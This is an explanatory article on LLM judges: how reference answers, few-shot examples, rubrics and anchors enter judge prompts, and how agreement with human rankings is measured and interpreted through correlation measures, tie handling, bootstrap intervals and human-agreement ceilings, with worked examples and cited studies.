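# How Reference Answers and Few-Shot Examples Affect the Agreement of LLM Judges with Human Rankings

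## What can an LLM judge be shown besides the answer it grades?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. People instruct it through written input called a prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score, compare or rank answers from people or other models. Each answer being judged is called a candidate answer. Developers use LLM judges to compare models on benchmarks and to produce the reward used to train a model to give better answers.

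Whatever the judge is shown, it stands in for a person. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the judge's key objective as approximating human preferences. The obvious test is therefore agreement, meaning how closely the judge's scores, choices or rankings match people's by a stated measure.

Human raters remain the standard, but Gabburo, Garg and colleagues (2023) call human annotation slow and expensive in *SQUARE*, and add that annotators agree poorly on whether a full-sentence answer is correct. For long answers, Krishna (2021) judged the usual human rating procedures unreliable in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. A researcher can use an LLM judge to grade thousands of answers under one set of instructions, though not always cheaply or repeatably. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) estimated that grading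 a family of models on 1,000 test items with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000, and noted that the owner of a closed model can change it between runs.

The older automatic method counts words. BLEU, which IBM researchers devised in 2001 for machine translation, and ROUGE, a family of measures for summaries, both score a text by the words it shares with a reference, that is, a text that somebody has already accepted as good. The weakness shows up on even a short question. Take "What is wifi vs bluetooth?" and suppose the reference reads: "Wi-Fi connects devices to a local network and the internet; Bluetooth links two nearby devices directly." Here are two candidates:

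- The headset answer: "Use Bluetooth to pair a headset with your phone and Wi-Fi to get the phone online."
- The swapped answer: "Bluetooth connects devices to a local network and the internet; Wi-Fi links two nearby devices directly."

The headset answer is right, and the swapped answer has the two technologies the wrong way round. All three texts are 16 words long, counting "Wi-Fi" as one word. ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, gives the swapped answer 16 out of 16 and the headset answer 6 out of 16. ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and gives the swapped answer 14 and the headset answer 4. BLEU also counts longer runs of words, but the headset answer shares no two-word run with the reference, so BLEU doesn't favor it either. The main reason to use an LLM judge is that it can respond to what the sentences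 mean.

### Scoring one answer, choosing between two, ordering several

The judge's task takes three forms. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) writes them with *x* for the question and *y* for an answer.

In pointwise judging, the model receives one answer and returns a score on a fixed scale, *r* = LM(*x*, *y*). On a scale from 3 (convincing) down to 0 (makes no sense), a judge might give the headset answer a 2 and the swapped answer a 0. When people assign such a grade, it is the answer's quality level. Sorting the scores produces a ranking, though a coarse scale leaves many ties. Kim and colleagues consider pointwise judging harder for the judge, which has no second answer to compare with, but more practical for the user, who needn't supply one.

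In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. Given the headset answer and the swapped answer, it should pick the headset answer. Some prompts allow finer verdicts. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-point scale from −2 (clear loss) through 0 (tie) to 2 (clear win). Some judges favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second, so Jayarao and colleagues run every pair in both orders. Producing a full ranking then requires combining the pairwise verdicts, by votes or by a tournament.

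In listwise judging, the judge sees all the candidate answers at once and ranks them. If a third candidate were "Both are wireless, but Wi-Fi is better", which is vague but not backwards, a sensible judge would rank the headset answer first, this one second and the swapped answer last. *Rank4Gen* (2026), which studies how to choose documents for a model to draw on, uses a listwise prompt that requires such a ranking, with each item marked true or false. Every item after the first false one must also be marked false.

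The three forms differ a good deal in how many judgments they require. Scoring *n* answers one at a time takes *n* judgments per question, while comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 models on 750 questions, or 231 pairs per question and 173,250 comparisons for each judge.

### Reference, few-shot example, rubric, anchor

So far, the judge's prompt has contained only a question and some candidate answers. It can also include four other things, which writers don't always distinguish.

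A reference answer is an answer to the same question as the candidate, placed in the prompt for comparison. Most often it is a gold reference, which the user takes to be correct or of top quality. Kim and colleagues define theirs as an answer that would score 5 out of 5. They explain that it lets the judge look at what the candidate and the reference have in common, instead of having to work out the answer from what it learned in training. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which trains judges for many languages, treats the reference as optional and distinguishes a reference-based mode from a reference-free one. Another model can write the gold reference, as Sonnet 3.5 did for Jayarao and colleagues.

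A reference can also be a bad answer. Gabburo and colleagues supply both correct and incorrect references, labeled as such, though their grader is a trained scoring model and not a prompted judge. In one of their examples, the question is which Dwayne Johnson films came out in 2017, and the correct reference names only *Baywatch*. One candidate answers *Baywatch* and *Jungle Cruise*, and another answers *Baywatch* and *The Fate of the Furious*. The two look equally right against that reference alone, but an incorrect reference that dates *Jungle Cruise* to 2021 shows that the first candidate is wrong. A judge can also be shown a reference list, in which several references are sorted from best to worst, and grade a candidate by finding its place in the list.

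A few-shot example is a complete judging case on some other question, with its verdict. It shows the judge what form the verdict should take and how strict to be, but gives no information about the question being graded. The term comes from the 2020 work of Brown and colleagues on the model GPT-3, which *The Prompt Report* (2024) quotes. In that work, few-shot means as many demonstrations as fit into the prompt (typically 10 to 100), one-shot means a single demonstration, and zero-shot means an instruction with no demonstrations. Judge prompts tend to contain fewer than 10. Jayarao and colleagues use three, five or seven labelled pairs. *MENLO* (2025), which grades how native-like a model's replies sound in 47 languages, uses three graded replies, one each from the bottom, middle and top of its five-point scale.

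A rubric is a written scoring guide that states what to value without answering the question. In one rubric from Kim and colleagues, the criterion is whether a non-expert could understand the response, and a sentence describes each score, from impenetrable jargon at 1 to complete clarity at 5. For pairwise judging, *M-Prometheus* keeps the criterion but drops the score descriptions, since the judge gives no score. The choice of rubric can reverse a verdict. Jayarao and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for different kinds of request, and a brief, polite refusal that does well under their rubric for dangerous requests would do badly under the one for ordinary instructions.

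An anchor is one fixed answer, or one fixed model, that every candidate is compared against. Using an anchor saves money by reducing the number of comparisons. With one of their 22 models as the anchor, Don-Yehiya and colleagues needed 16,500 comparisons per judge instead of 173,250. Two widely used benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, work this way. The method assumes transitivity (if model A loses to the anchor and the anchor loses to model B, then A would also lose to B), which doesn't always hold.

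An anchor is easy to mistake for a reference, because both are answers to the question at hand. The difference lies in what the judge has to do with them. The anchor is a rival, and the verdict is about whether the candidate beats it. The reference is an aid to the decision and receives no verdict. The same text could play either part, depending on the instruction. (Loose usage adds to the muddle. Jayarao and colleagues write of "anchoring" judgments against a reference, and *MENLO* of anchoring them against another candidate.)

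All four can sit in a single pairwise prompt, shown here in schematic form:

| Part | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Decide which of two answers to the question is better. Reply "A" or "B". |
| Rubric | Prefer the answer that is correct and gives a difference a beginner could use. Ignore length. |
| Few-shot example | Question: What is a virus vs a bacterium? Answer A: "Both are germs." Answer B: "A bacterium is a living cell; a virus copies itself only inside a living cell." Better answer: B. |
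| Question | What is wifi vs bluetooth? |
| Reference answer | "Wi-Fi connects devices to a local network and the internet; Bluetooth links two nearby devices directly." |
| Answer A (the anchor) | "Both are wireless, but Wi-Fi is better." |
| Answer B (the candidate) | "Use Bluetooth to pair a headset with your phone and Wi-Fi to get the phone online." |

The labels in the left-hand column are for the human reader. The judge need not be told that Answer A is an anchor, meaning that the same model supplies the opposing answer in every comparison. The order of the parts can vary. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, put the reference before the two answers and the rubric after them.

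### Zero-shot prompts can contain references

The reference row and the few-shot row of that prompt can each be included without the other. "Zero-shot" means only that the prompt contains no worked cases from other questions. A zero-shot prompt may still contain one or several references, and a few-shot prompt may contain no reference to the current question. The broader term "in-context learning" doesn't distinguish references from few-shot examples. *The Prompt Report* notes that Brown and colleagues seem to define it in two ways, once so broadly that an instruction alone would qualify and once as few-shot prompting only.

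Two yes-or-no choices give four kinds of prompt:

| | No reference answer | One or more reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| No few-shot examples (zero-shot) | Question and candidates only, as in the baseline of Jayarao and colleagues | Their reference prompt; the *Rank4Gen* prompt, with one "standard answer" and several candidates |
| Few-shot examples | Their prompt with labelled pairs; *MENLO* with three graded replies | The schematic prompt above |

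A rubric can go with any of the four. *MENLO*, for instance, keeps the same five-point rubric with and without its graded replies.

Published prompts in the bottom right-hand cell can be hard to classify. *SedarEval* (2025), a benchmark with a separate rubric for each question, combines a reference answer, a rubric and "scoring examples" in one template, and compiles all three separately for each question. If the scoring examples are graded answers to the question being judged, they are additional references with scores attached. They would then give the judge information about the subject as well as the grading, so any benefit from them would not be evidence for few-shot prompting in the sense used here.

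### Questions with one answer and questions with many

How much a single reference answer can help a judge depends on the question. A factoid question has a definite factual answer. In *A Non-Factoid Question-Answering Taxonomy*, Bolotova, Blinov and colleagues told their study participants to expect a short sentence containing a word, a phrase or the name of an entity for questions beginning with words such as "who", "where" or "when". A non-factoid question calls for a longer passage, such as an explanation or an opinion, and many different passages can answer it well. Bolotova and colleagues sort these questions into six categories: instruction, reason, evidence-based, comparison, experience and debate. For example, "What is wifi vs bluetooth?" begins like a request for a definition, but it is a comparison question, and the expected answer is a list of key differences or similarities.

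To grade answers to "In what year did Bluetooth first appear?", a judge needs little more than the reference "1998", because the year alone determines whether an answer is correct, however it is worded. The comparison question has more than one good answer. One explains what each technology is for. Another says that Bluetooth typically reaches less than 10 metres and uses little power, while Wi-Fi can cover a home. Both are correct but have almost no content in common, so whichever one becomes the reference, the other can seem to miss the point.

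Researchers on dialogue systems call this the one-to-many problem. *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) gives the example of a conversation about a break-in. If the reference reply asks when the break-in happened, a word-overlap measure may penalise a reply that asks whether anyone is hurt, even though that question is at least as sensible. A single reference can also favour bland replies such as "I don't know", because they use common words.

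The two kinds of question overlap somewhat. Gabburo and colleagues give the example "When is the next world cup", which has the form of a factoid question but has different correct answers for football and cricket. They propose supplying more references, but concede that collecting a set diverse enough to cover everything a good answer might contain is difficult and very expensive.

Unlike a word-counting metric, an LLM judge can use its stored knowledge to accept a correct point that the reference leaves out, if the instruction allows it. The *Rank4Gen* prompt leaves little room for this, because the judge must decide whether each candidate fully covers the key points of the standard answer. Under that instruction, the headset answer could lose marks for never mentioning a local network.

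## How is agreement with human rankings measured?

Suppose that a judge scores five answers to one question from 0 to 10, and that people have already graded the same answers from 0 to 3:

| Answer | Human grade | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 6 |
| D | 1 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 2 |

The judge gets the general order right, but it ranks B above A where people prefer A, and it misses the difference between C and D. The correct value for its agreement with people ranges from 0.12 to 0.90, depending on which of the measures below is used.

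### Counting pairs

Five answers make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if people and the judge put its two answers in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Seven pairs are concordant (AC, AD, AE, BD, BE, CE and DE) and one is discordant (AB). The other two are neither, because people tie B with C and the judge ties C with D.

Kendall's tau is the surplus of concordant pairs over discordant ones, as a share of the total. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order). Its two common versions differ in the total they divide by:

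- tau-a = (concordant − discordant) / all pairs = (7 − 1) / 10 = 0.60
- tau-b = (concordant − discordant) / √(pairs that people don't tie × pairs that the judge doesn't tie) = 6 / √(9 × 9) = 0.67

Kendall's tau-a and tau-b are equal unless there are ties. Tau-b corrects for ties because they keep tau-a below 1 even when a judge reproduces the human grades exactly.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) recommends a version in which a judge's tie counts as right only if people also tie that pair. This version gives 7/10 = 0.70. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for its main results.

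None of the three figures reflects the size of the gap between two scores, so a judge's scores of 9 and 6 count the same as 9 and 8. Swapping the best two answers also affects each figure as much as swapping the worst two, though the first mistake matters much more to someone who only wants to pick the best answer.

Rank-biased overlap, a measure from research on search engines, gives more weight to agreement at the top of the rankings. For each depth *d*, it uses the share of the top *d* answers that the two rankings have in common, *A*(*d*). The result is a weighted sum of these shares: (1 − *p*) × [*A*(1) + *p* *A*(2) + *p*² *A*(3) + …], where *p* lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller *p* puts more weight on the top. In the example, with ties broken alphabetically, the rankings share nothing at depth 1 and everything from depth 2 on. With *p* = 0.9, and assuming full overlap beyond the fifth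 place, the result is 0.90. If the judge had swapped D and E instead of A and B, it would have been 0.98. The measure does not account for the size of score differences, and its value depends on the choice of *p* and on how ties are broken.

### Using ranks, scores or labels

Pearson's *r* uses the scores themselves. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study that compares LLM judges with human annotators, gives the usual formula, in which *x* and *y* are the two sets of scores and x̄ and ȳ their means:

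*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² × Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

For the five answers this is 10.4 / √(5.2 × 28.8) = 0.85. It is higher than tau because the judge's one reversal is narrow, 9 against 8, and because the judge and the humans both put E far below the rest. Without E, *r* falls to 0.54, so much of the apparent agreement comes from a single, obviously bad answer. Pearson's *r* also assumes a straight-line relationship, and a judge with a perfect order but unevenly spaced scores gets less than 1. It also ignores the level of the scores, and would still be 0.85 if the judge had given every answer two points less.

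Spearman's rho is Pearson's formula applied to ranks, with tied answers each given the average of the places they occupy. People's ranks are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 4, 5 and the judge's are 2, 1, 3.5, 3.5, 5, so rho = 7.25 / 9.5 = 0.76. Many textbooks give a shortcut based on squared rank differences, but it is exact only without ties and would give 0.78 here. Like tau, rho does not depend on how far apart the scores are, but it falls more when an answer is several places out than when it is one place out.

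Cohen's kappa is for labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", or for grades on the same scale. It asks how far the raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To use kappa here, one has to convert the judge's scores to the human grading scale. If 8 or more counts as 3, 5 to 7 as 2, 3 or 4 as 1, and anything less as 0, the judge's grades become 3, 3, 2, 2, 0. Three of the five match the human grades, so observed agreement is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.28, calculated by multiplying each grade's share of the human column by its share of the judge's column and adding the products. Kappa is then 0.32 / 0.72 = 0.44. If the top grade starts at 9 instead of 8, only two grades match and kappa drops to 0.12, although the judge's scores haven't changed.

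Plain kappa also treats a 3 given for a 2 the same as a 3 given for a 0. Quadratically weighted kappa, common in essay scoring, penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, and is 0.83 with the first set of cut-offs. Merging labels can change kappa too. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark of geographic questions, the judge Claude Fable 5.1 and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.685 with four labels and 0.74 with the labels merged into acceptable and wrong.

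When nearly all answers deserve the same label, kappa can be low even though raters almost always agree. In one part of *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three human annotators had a raw agreement of 0.976 but a Fleiss' kappa (a version for more than two raters) of only 0.324. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.96, so even perfect agreement would be only about 0.04 above chance. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. Reporting both seems right, because a judge that always gives the common label would have high raw agreement.

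### What a tie is worth

With only two tied pairs in ten, the treatment of ties already moves the worked example a long way:

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 6/10 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 6/9 | 0.67 |
| tau with every tied pair dropped | 6/8 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy, ties must match | 7/10 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, human ties dropped, judge's ties worth half | 7.5/9 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy, every tied pair dropped | 7/8 | 0.88 |

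LLM judges produce far more ties than this. GPT-4, prompted to score translations, tied between 47% and 70% of the pairs in the three language pairs that Deutsch and colleagues examined. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, let GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different values, with ties in about two thirds of pairs. (Judges that place an answer in a short reference list have even fewer values to choose from, a problem that belongs with that method.)

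Deutsch and colleagues use a small example to show that tau can fail to reward a metric for predicting ties correctly. The human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One metric gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1, which gets only one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which misses all six human ties. Tau-b is nearly equal for the two, at 0.78 and 0.77, and tau-a is higher for the second, at 0.60 against 0.47. Pairwise accuracy that counts matching ties as correct is 0.93 for the first and 0.60 for the second.

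That rule, however, penalizes judges that rarely give tied scores. Deutsch and colleagues address this by treating scores that are close enough together as ties, choosing the threshold that gives each metric its best accuracy. Whether human ties should be trusted this much depends on where they come from. Two translations in which experts found no errors are probably equally good, but two answers that both got a 2 on a four-point scale may still differ in quality, because each point on the scale covers a wide range.

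When a judge must also match human ties, it can score below the 0.5 of a coin toss without reversing the human order. If people never tie, for example, a judge that ties everything scores zero. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.23 for GPT-4o-mini on one set of scientific surveys, which could reflect such ties, or refusals and overlong prompts, which they also count as errors.

If the judge gives every answer to a question the same score, tau-b, rho and *r* can't be calculated because they require division by zero. Researchers tend to leave such questions out of the average, which favors a judge that ties on hard questions. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by rounding one metric's scores into a few bins. Its average correlation rose by a wide margin because the difficult cases were left out.

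Ties may also result from how the judge is asked to compare answers. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. Direct comparison reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised agreement with the reference labels, counting a tie as half right, from 60.5% to 80.6%. The sample included 500 pairs chosen to be easy, which raise the figures somewhat. But on pairs that GPT-5 had scored equally and where the labels marked one answer as better, its direct choice was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often distinguish answers to which it had given the same score.

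### One question at a time, or all answers together

A test set normally contains many questions with several answers each, and there is more than one way to get from there to a single number. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, distinguish four:

- pool all answers to all questions and calculate one correlation;
- calculate a correlation among the answers to each question, then average over questions;
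- calculate a correlation among the answers of each system (the model or program that wrote them), then average over systems;
- average each system's scores over all questions, then correlate the systems' averages.

The correlation over all answers pooled together can contradict the average of the correlations for each question. Suppose the two answers to an easy question have human grades 3 and 2, and the two answers to a hard question have grades 1 and 0. The judge scores the easy question's answers 8 and 9, and the hard question's answers 2 and 3. It ranks both pairs in the opposite order from the humans, so the average correlation per question is −1. The pooled *r* is 0.81, because the judge, like the humans, scores the answers to the easy question higher than the answers to the hard one.

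Landesberg found something similar in real data, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, with four answers to each prompt. GPT-5's scores had a pooled correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels, and these differences don't help decide which of four answers to the same prompt is best. When GPT-5 picked the best answer to each prompt, it achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect picking would have achieved. The labels were scores stored with the dataset, not new human ratings, but the same calculations would apply to either.

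Gao and colleagues tested the four methods with Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations on six datasets and 32 automatic metrics, some of them based on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. Pooled Pearson correlation was best at telling two metrics apart and gave the most stable ranking of metrics. But these strengths don't make it the right measure of whether a judge ranks the answers to a question as people do, which requires the average over questions.

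The values behind that average are very coarse when a question has few candidates. With two answers and no ties, tau is either 1 or −1. With three, it can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a judge that guesses will score 1 on about one question in six. With four, each reversed pair still changes tau by 0.33. Leaving E out of the worked example lowers tau-b from 0.67 to 0.40. A single such value means little, but averaging over more questions reduces the noise. If a judge guesses the order of four untied answers, tau has a standard deviation of 0.49 for one question and 0.05 for the average over 100 questions.

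Ranking whole systems is much easier than ranking answers. A judge that scores one answer too high and the next too low can still get the system's average about right. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Claude Fable 5.1 and the human annotator had a kappa of 0.685 on single answers. On the same data, their Spearman correlation was 0.96 for the error rates of whole system configurations. A correlation that high is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't mean that the judge can be trusted on any one answer.

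Agreement also depends on how much the compared models differ in quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as this gap widened. A test set full of lopsided pairs will make any judge look better, so agreement figures from different test sets are hard to compare.

### How sure is the number?

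Most researchers use a bootstrap to find out how much a result depends on the particular questions in the test set. If the set has 100 questions, for example, they draw 100 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so some come up more than once and others not at all. They keep all the answers to each question drawn and recalculate the measure. They repeat this at least 1,000 times, then cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining results is a 95% confidence interval.

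Resampling should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent. Landesberg resampled whole prompts 1,000 times and got an interval of 0.23 to 0.30 around the within-prompt correlation of 0.27. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) resampled single answers 5,000 times, although its 300 answers came from 100 questions with three answers each. The correlation with human ratings was 0.275 for Llama 3 8B (interval 0.145 to 0.405) and 0.340 for Qwen2.5 7B (interval 0.178 to 0.491). Resampling by question might well have made these already wide intervals wider.

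To compare two judges or two prompts, it's better to calculate both results on each draw and take an interval for the difference. Variation from easy or hard questions then largely cancels. Tiwari did this to see whether adjusting for answer length changed Qwen2.5 7B's correlation. The change was 0.024, and its interval, 0.006 to 0.051, excluded zero, even though the interval for the correlation was more than 0.3 wide. The same approach suits an experiment that runs one judge with and without a reference answer.

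### The human ceiling

People disagree with each other, so an LLM judge can't agree with all of them. Whether 66% agreement is poor or as high as can be expected depends on how often two people would agree on the same answers. Measuring that requires at least two human ratings of each item. Researchers can then use the same measure to compare agreement between pairs of people with agreement between the judge and one person at a time.

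Zheng and colleagues did this for MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with a follow-up to each. Six models answered, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, chose between pairs of answers. Zheng and colleagues define the agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen member of each type will agree on a randomly chosen question. For people compared with people, the two have to be different individuals. The results for the opening questions were:

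| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| The majority of people and one person | 81% | 90% |
| Random choice | 33% | 50% |

GPT-4 compares two answers directly here, and a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped counts as a tie. The well-known claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more often than they agree with each other comes from the right-hand column. That column excludes ties, which removes over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, both agreement rates are nearly 20 points lower.

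Beating the human figure is also less of a feat than it sounds. Suppose that two people vote for the first answer and one for the second. Of the three possible pairs of people only one agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge that votes for the first answer agrees with two people out of three. Simply by siding with the majority, it does twice as well as the people do. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat the agreement between the majority and one person as the real upper limit, and GPT-4 is below it in both columns. (The limit is a little generous, since each person's own vote helps to make up the majority.)

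*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on 20 datasets. For many of the datasets, it also calculated a ceiling of this kind by comparing single raters with the combined verdict of all raters. GPT-4o came close to the ceiling on a test of factual consistency in summaries, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.74. On one of the dialogue datasets, its kappa was 0.05 against a ceiling of 0.58. People agreed fairly well on that dataset, so the subjectivity of the task alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's low score.

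An LLM judge and a human rater can be compared fairly only if both are measured against the same target. The average of several raters is less noisy than a single rater's scores, so it is easier to agree with. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), five LLM judges had an average correlation of 0.418 with single raters on one criterion, while the raters had an average correlation of 0.474 with each other. When the judges were measured against the mean of three raters, their correlation rose to 0.519, and they appeared to outperform the raters. To correct for this, Mukherjee and colleagues hold out one rater and compare both that rater and the judge with the mean of the other two.

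*M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, compares a correlation between averages with a correlation between individuals. The mean of three LLM judges had a correlation of 0.78 with the mean of three people, which the paper describes as at least as high as the 0.71 between individual people. The comparable correlation, between a single judge and a single person, was about 0.65.

The ceiling set by human agreement is also an estimate. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests models for undesirable behavior, the LLM judge agreed with people in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and people agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90. With so few comparisons, the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. The ceiling can also vary by criterion. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), two people checked an LLM judge's labels for 741 facts from meeting summaries. The judge matched human agreement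 on completeness but not on conciseness or faithfulness, a difference that a single overall figure would have hidden.

### Equal correlations, very different grades

If a judge scores every answer two points lower, its tau, rho and *r* don't change. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how large such shifts are in practice. Twelve LLM judges from four providers each scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, the Brazilian school-leaving exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the analysis plan before collecting any data.

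All twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed widely. On the same essays, Llama 3.3 70B (correlation 0.50) scored 30 points higher on average than the human graders, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (correlation 0.53) scored 189 points lower, a gap of 219 points between the two models. The bootstrap interval for the gap is 212 to 226, so chance doesn't explain it.

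The human scores for these essays came from online correction services, with one set of scores per essay and no record of who gave it. This makes it uncertain how far each judge is from a proper human standard, but it doesn't affect the differences between judges. To measure how much human raters differ, Sunkavalli used 1,400 English essays that two trained people had each scored. Their average severity differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the gap between the most severe and most lenient LLM judges was 15% to 33%. Comparing the extremes of eleven judges with a single pair of people exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of the judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times that of the people.

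The consequences depend on what the scores are for. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed with the human graders but failed with Amazon's Nova Lite. Correcting Nova Lite's average score using 100 human-scored essays cut this to 10%, but another 16% then passed that the human graders had failed. A new model version can also shift the scale. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 had, which anyone tracking results over time could mistake for a sharp decline in students' writing.

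If one judge ranks all the answers to a question, however, a constant shift cancels out. Severity becomes a problem when answers need a fixed grade, when different judges score different answers, or when the shift isn't constant. Compared with the human raters, the judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones in two of the four sets of English essays. A report on a pointwise judge should therefore include its mean difference from the human scores as well as a correlation.

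### Agreement with itself and with other models

Researchers sometimes offer two other kinds of agreement as evidence that a judge is reliable. One is self-consistency, where the judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same answer again. The other is agreement among different models. Both are easy to measure because neither requires human raters.

Tiwari's experiment measured the self-consistency of LLM judges separately from their agreement with people. GPT-2, a very small model with 124 million parameters, wrote three answers to each of 100 questions, and nine people rated every answer from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B then scored each answer three times under the same rubric. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3%. Both judges' scores correlated only weakly with the average human rating, and Llama was less accurate than Qwen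 despite being more consistent. Llama's correlation was 0.275 and its scores were on average 23 points too high, compared with 0.340 and 10 points for Qwen. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain the weak correlations, because their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other.

These judges are small and the answers unusually bad, so the correlations are weak evidence about current models. But larger judges can also be consistent without being accurate. In Sunkavalli's study, nine of the twelve judges were dependable on a single run by the usual standard, and the other three needed only two runs. Yet even the best judge came closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater did on only one of the four sets of English essays. Averaging repeated scores reduces random variation, but if the judge is 150 points too harsh, the average will be too. Setting the temperature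 to 0, so that a model always chooses its most probable next word, also removed much of the variation between runs, and all of it for one judge. Few-shot examples can likewise make a judge more consistent without bringing it closer to human judgments, as Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4.

Agreement among models is a more tempting substitute, since it looks like independent confirmation. Mukherjee and colleagues tested it on answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people had rated each of 1,182 answers, and the judges were DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. All the figures are average correlations between two individual raters:

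| Criterion | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

On the first two criteria, the models agree with each other about as well as people do, but they agree with people much less, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. On task quality, which has conditions that a judge can check, their agreement with people gets most of the way to the level of agreement between people. Mukherjee and colleagues describe this as a contrast between subjective and objective criteria. That reading is plausible, but the study includes only one objective criterion, which isn't enough to establish a general rule.

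The gap was wider when the judges had to choose the better of two answers to a health question. Over 2,430 pairs, the kappa between models was 0.445 and the kappa between models and people was 0.128. The dataset combines its human annotators' judgments into a single verdict, so the 0.128 can't be compared with the agreement between annotators.

If judges share their errors, averaging more of them will bring limited gains. On task quality, the mean of two judges was closer to the human reference than a held-out person was. On the other two criteria, even all five judges together did not match the held-out person. Mukherjee and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that adding any number of judges of the same kind would still leave small gaps, of about 0.03 and 0.01 in correlation. However, this extrapolation compares an unlimited panel of models with one person.

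## Does one good reference answer improve agreement, and for which judges?

A good reference answer usually improves agreement, though a strong judge may gain almost nothing. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave eleven open-weight judges a reference written by GPT-4o, and the judges' agreement with people rose by four or five percentage points on average. The weakest judges gained eight or nine points, and one of the stronger ones got slightly worse. A reference helps most when the question has a definite answer to check, and much less when the judge has to compare long reports.

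### Knowledge and scale

A reference can help in two ways. First, it can supply information that the judge lacks. Even a judge that can't distinguish Wi-Fi from Bluetooth on its own can detect that the swapped answer contradicts a correct reference in the prompt.

A reference answer is also meant to fix the scoring scale, since judges differ so much in severity. If the prompt contains an answer that counts as a 5, at least one point on the scale is defined.

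A reference answer is likely to improve a ranking reliably only through the knowledge it adds, because correcting a constant shift in one judge's scores doesn't change their order. A better scale can still break ties by spreading the scores out, and it makes scores for different questions easier to compare. Pairwise judging has no scale to correct, so any improvement there must come from knowledge or from a clearer idea of what a good answer looks like.

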